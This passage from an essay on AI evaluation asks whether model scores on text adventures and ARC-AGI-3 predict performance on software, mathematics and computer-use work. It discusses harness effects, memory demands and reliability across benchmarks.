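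One argument against generalising from game scores is that text games differ from other work. A text game is a closed world with a fixed vocabulary, and its designer has made sure that a solution exists. The designer may also have hidden that solution behind a joke or an odd association, such as the red hat that gets a player past a rooster. Someone repairing a program doesn't know whether a repair is possible, but nobody has deliberately disguised the fault. A game player usually has no tools and can't ask a colleague. Li and colleagues note that researchers have done little to measure how faithfully simulated environments represent real tasks, and that existing environments are poorly suited to situations with several agents.

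*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* adds a criterion from the researcher Ofir Press, who asks whether a system that solves a benchmark would make a person more productive. A system that finishes *Zork I* would not. But a test can be informative even when the task itself isn't useful. We trust eye charts, for example, because their results match how well people see elsewhere. Researchers have barely begun to measure whether scores on text games match how well agents do other work.

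Some of the differences also come from the harness rather than the games. GPT-6 Astra won NetHack using its own programs and notes. When ARC Prize let the model run code, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle fights and predict guards' movements in one maze game. Playing with such a harness is closer to ordinary software work, but the score then reflects both the model and its tools.

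### Models that work well and play badly

Several models have done poorly at games but well at difficult work, which suggests that the two don't make the same demands. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. It earned only about a tenth of the points in *Sorcerer* and *Spellbreaker*, two Infocom adventures from the 1980s, though the missing colour code may explain its result on *Sorcerer*.

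We can also compare results over time, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published the first three work results in the table. OpenAI published the computer use result, and the programmer Simon Willison lists the security result.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | +54.9 |
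| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks at a command line) | 37% | 56% | +19 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about software) | 54% | 62% | +8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72% | 68% | −4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 65.7% | 72.6% | +6.9 |
| ExploitGym (attacks on software) | 30.3% | 42.4% | +12.1 |

The game score rose far more than any of the others, and one software score fell. GPT-5.6 Sol was already completing about two thirds of OSWorld's tasks, at roughly 75 minutes each, so it could pursue a goal for a long time. Its low game score would have been a poor predictor of that ability. This comparison covers only two models from one company, though, and a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another.

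The harness probably explains part of the mismatch. Artificial Analysis tested the coding tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding program, which keeps a model's reasoning and uses compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol had neither on ARC-AGI-3, so its memory was worse in the game than in the coding tasks.

Memory matters less in software work for other reasons too. A program's files hold its current state, and an agent can open or search them again at any time, whereas a player of *Zork I* has to remember where every object is. The agent can also undo a change, and a failed test often shows which line is at fault. Models have also been trained on a lot of code. An agent can therefore do long software tasks despite weaknesses that would make it fail at a text adventure.

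The game experiments support this explanation. Models got further in TextQuests when they could restore earlier positions, and further in NetHack when they could search a log of their actions. Programmers routinely have tools for both. This suggests that games and work share demands, but that software tools handle some of them at work.

If so, a low score on a text game is most informative about jobs in which the agent must keep track of events itself. Suppose an agent handles a customer's complaint over several hours of conversation, without a form or a database. It has to remember what the customer has already tried and notice when a new answer contradicts an old one. Poor play in *Zork I* would predict this agent's failures better than those of an agent that repairs software. Testing this would require scores on both kinds of work from the same models, in harnesses that handle memory the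 same way.

### What a high score leaves untested

A model that scores high on one test can score low on another, even one by the same makers. In ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, a model studies a few example grids and applies the rule behind them to a new one, without taking any actions in between. ARC Prize's *Results* list Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Part of the drop may come from the harness, but both models are evidently much worse at discovering rules by acting than at inferring them from examples.

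Similar problems arise within a single test. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one entrant in its ARC-AGI-3 competition found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. A developer who tunes an agent on a few known games may therefore learn little about how it will do on new ones. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses 20 games to test how well an agent can apply what it has learned to a new instance of a game.

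A high score also means different things depending on how a system achieved it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly less, 70.3%, in the standard harness, though the conditions were different. Developers built the winning system for this competition, so its score is no reason to expect that it could also prove theorems or repair software. There is evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra has such abilities, but it doesn't come from the games.

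ARC Prize says its games are tightly bounded and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite end. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robustly it can build world models. He suspects it will have many problems with open-ended tasks and do best where answers can be checked. The OSWorld result gives his view some support, because a model that scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 still failed more than a quarter of OSWorld's tasks. But OSWorld's answers can also be checked, so the result doesn't test the main part of his prediction.

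Many game results, including those of TextQuests and *Earthborne Rangers*, also show little about reliability because they reward the best moment or the best attempt. GPT-6 Astra won one of three NetHack games, and its deaths in the other two had no consequences. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* argues that an agent that succeeds once and fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average looks strong. If an agent processes invoices correctly 95% of the time, it will get 20 in a row right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and someone may have to find and correct the mistakes.

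Games also define success for the player. Even in ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the goal, reaching it starts the next level. An agent that writes a report or redesigns a database gets no such signal. It has to judge whether the work is good enough, whether the person who asked for it would now want something different, and when to stop and ask.
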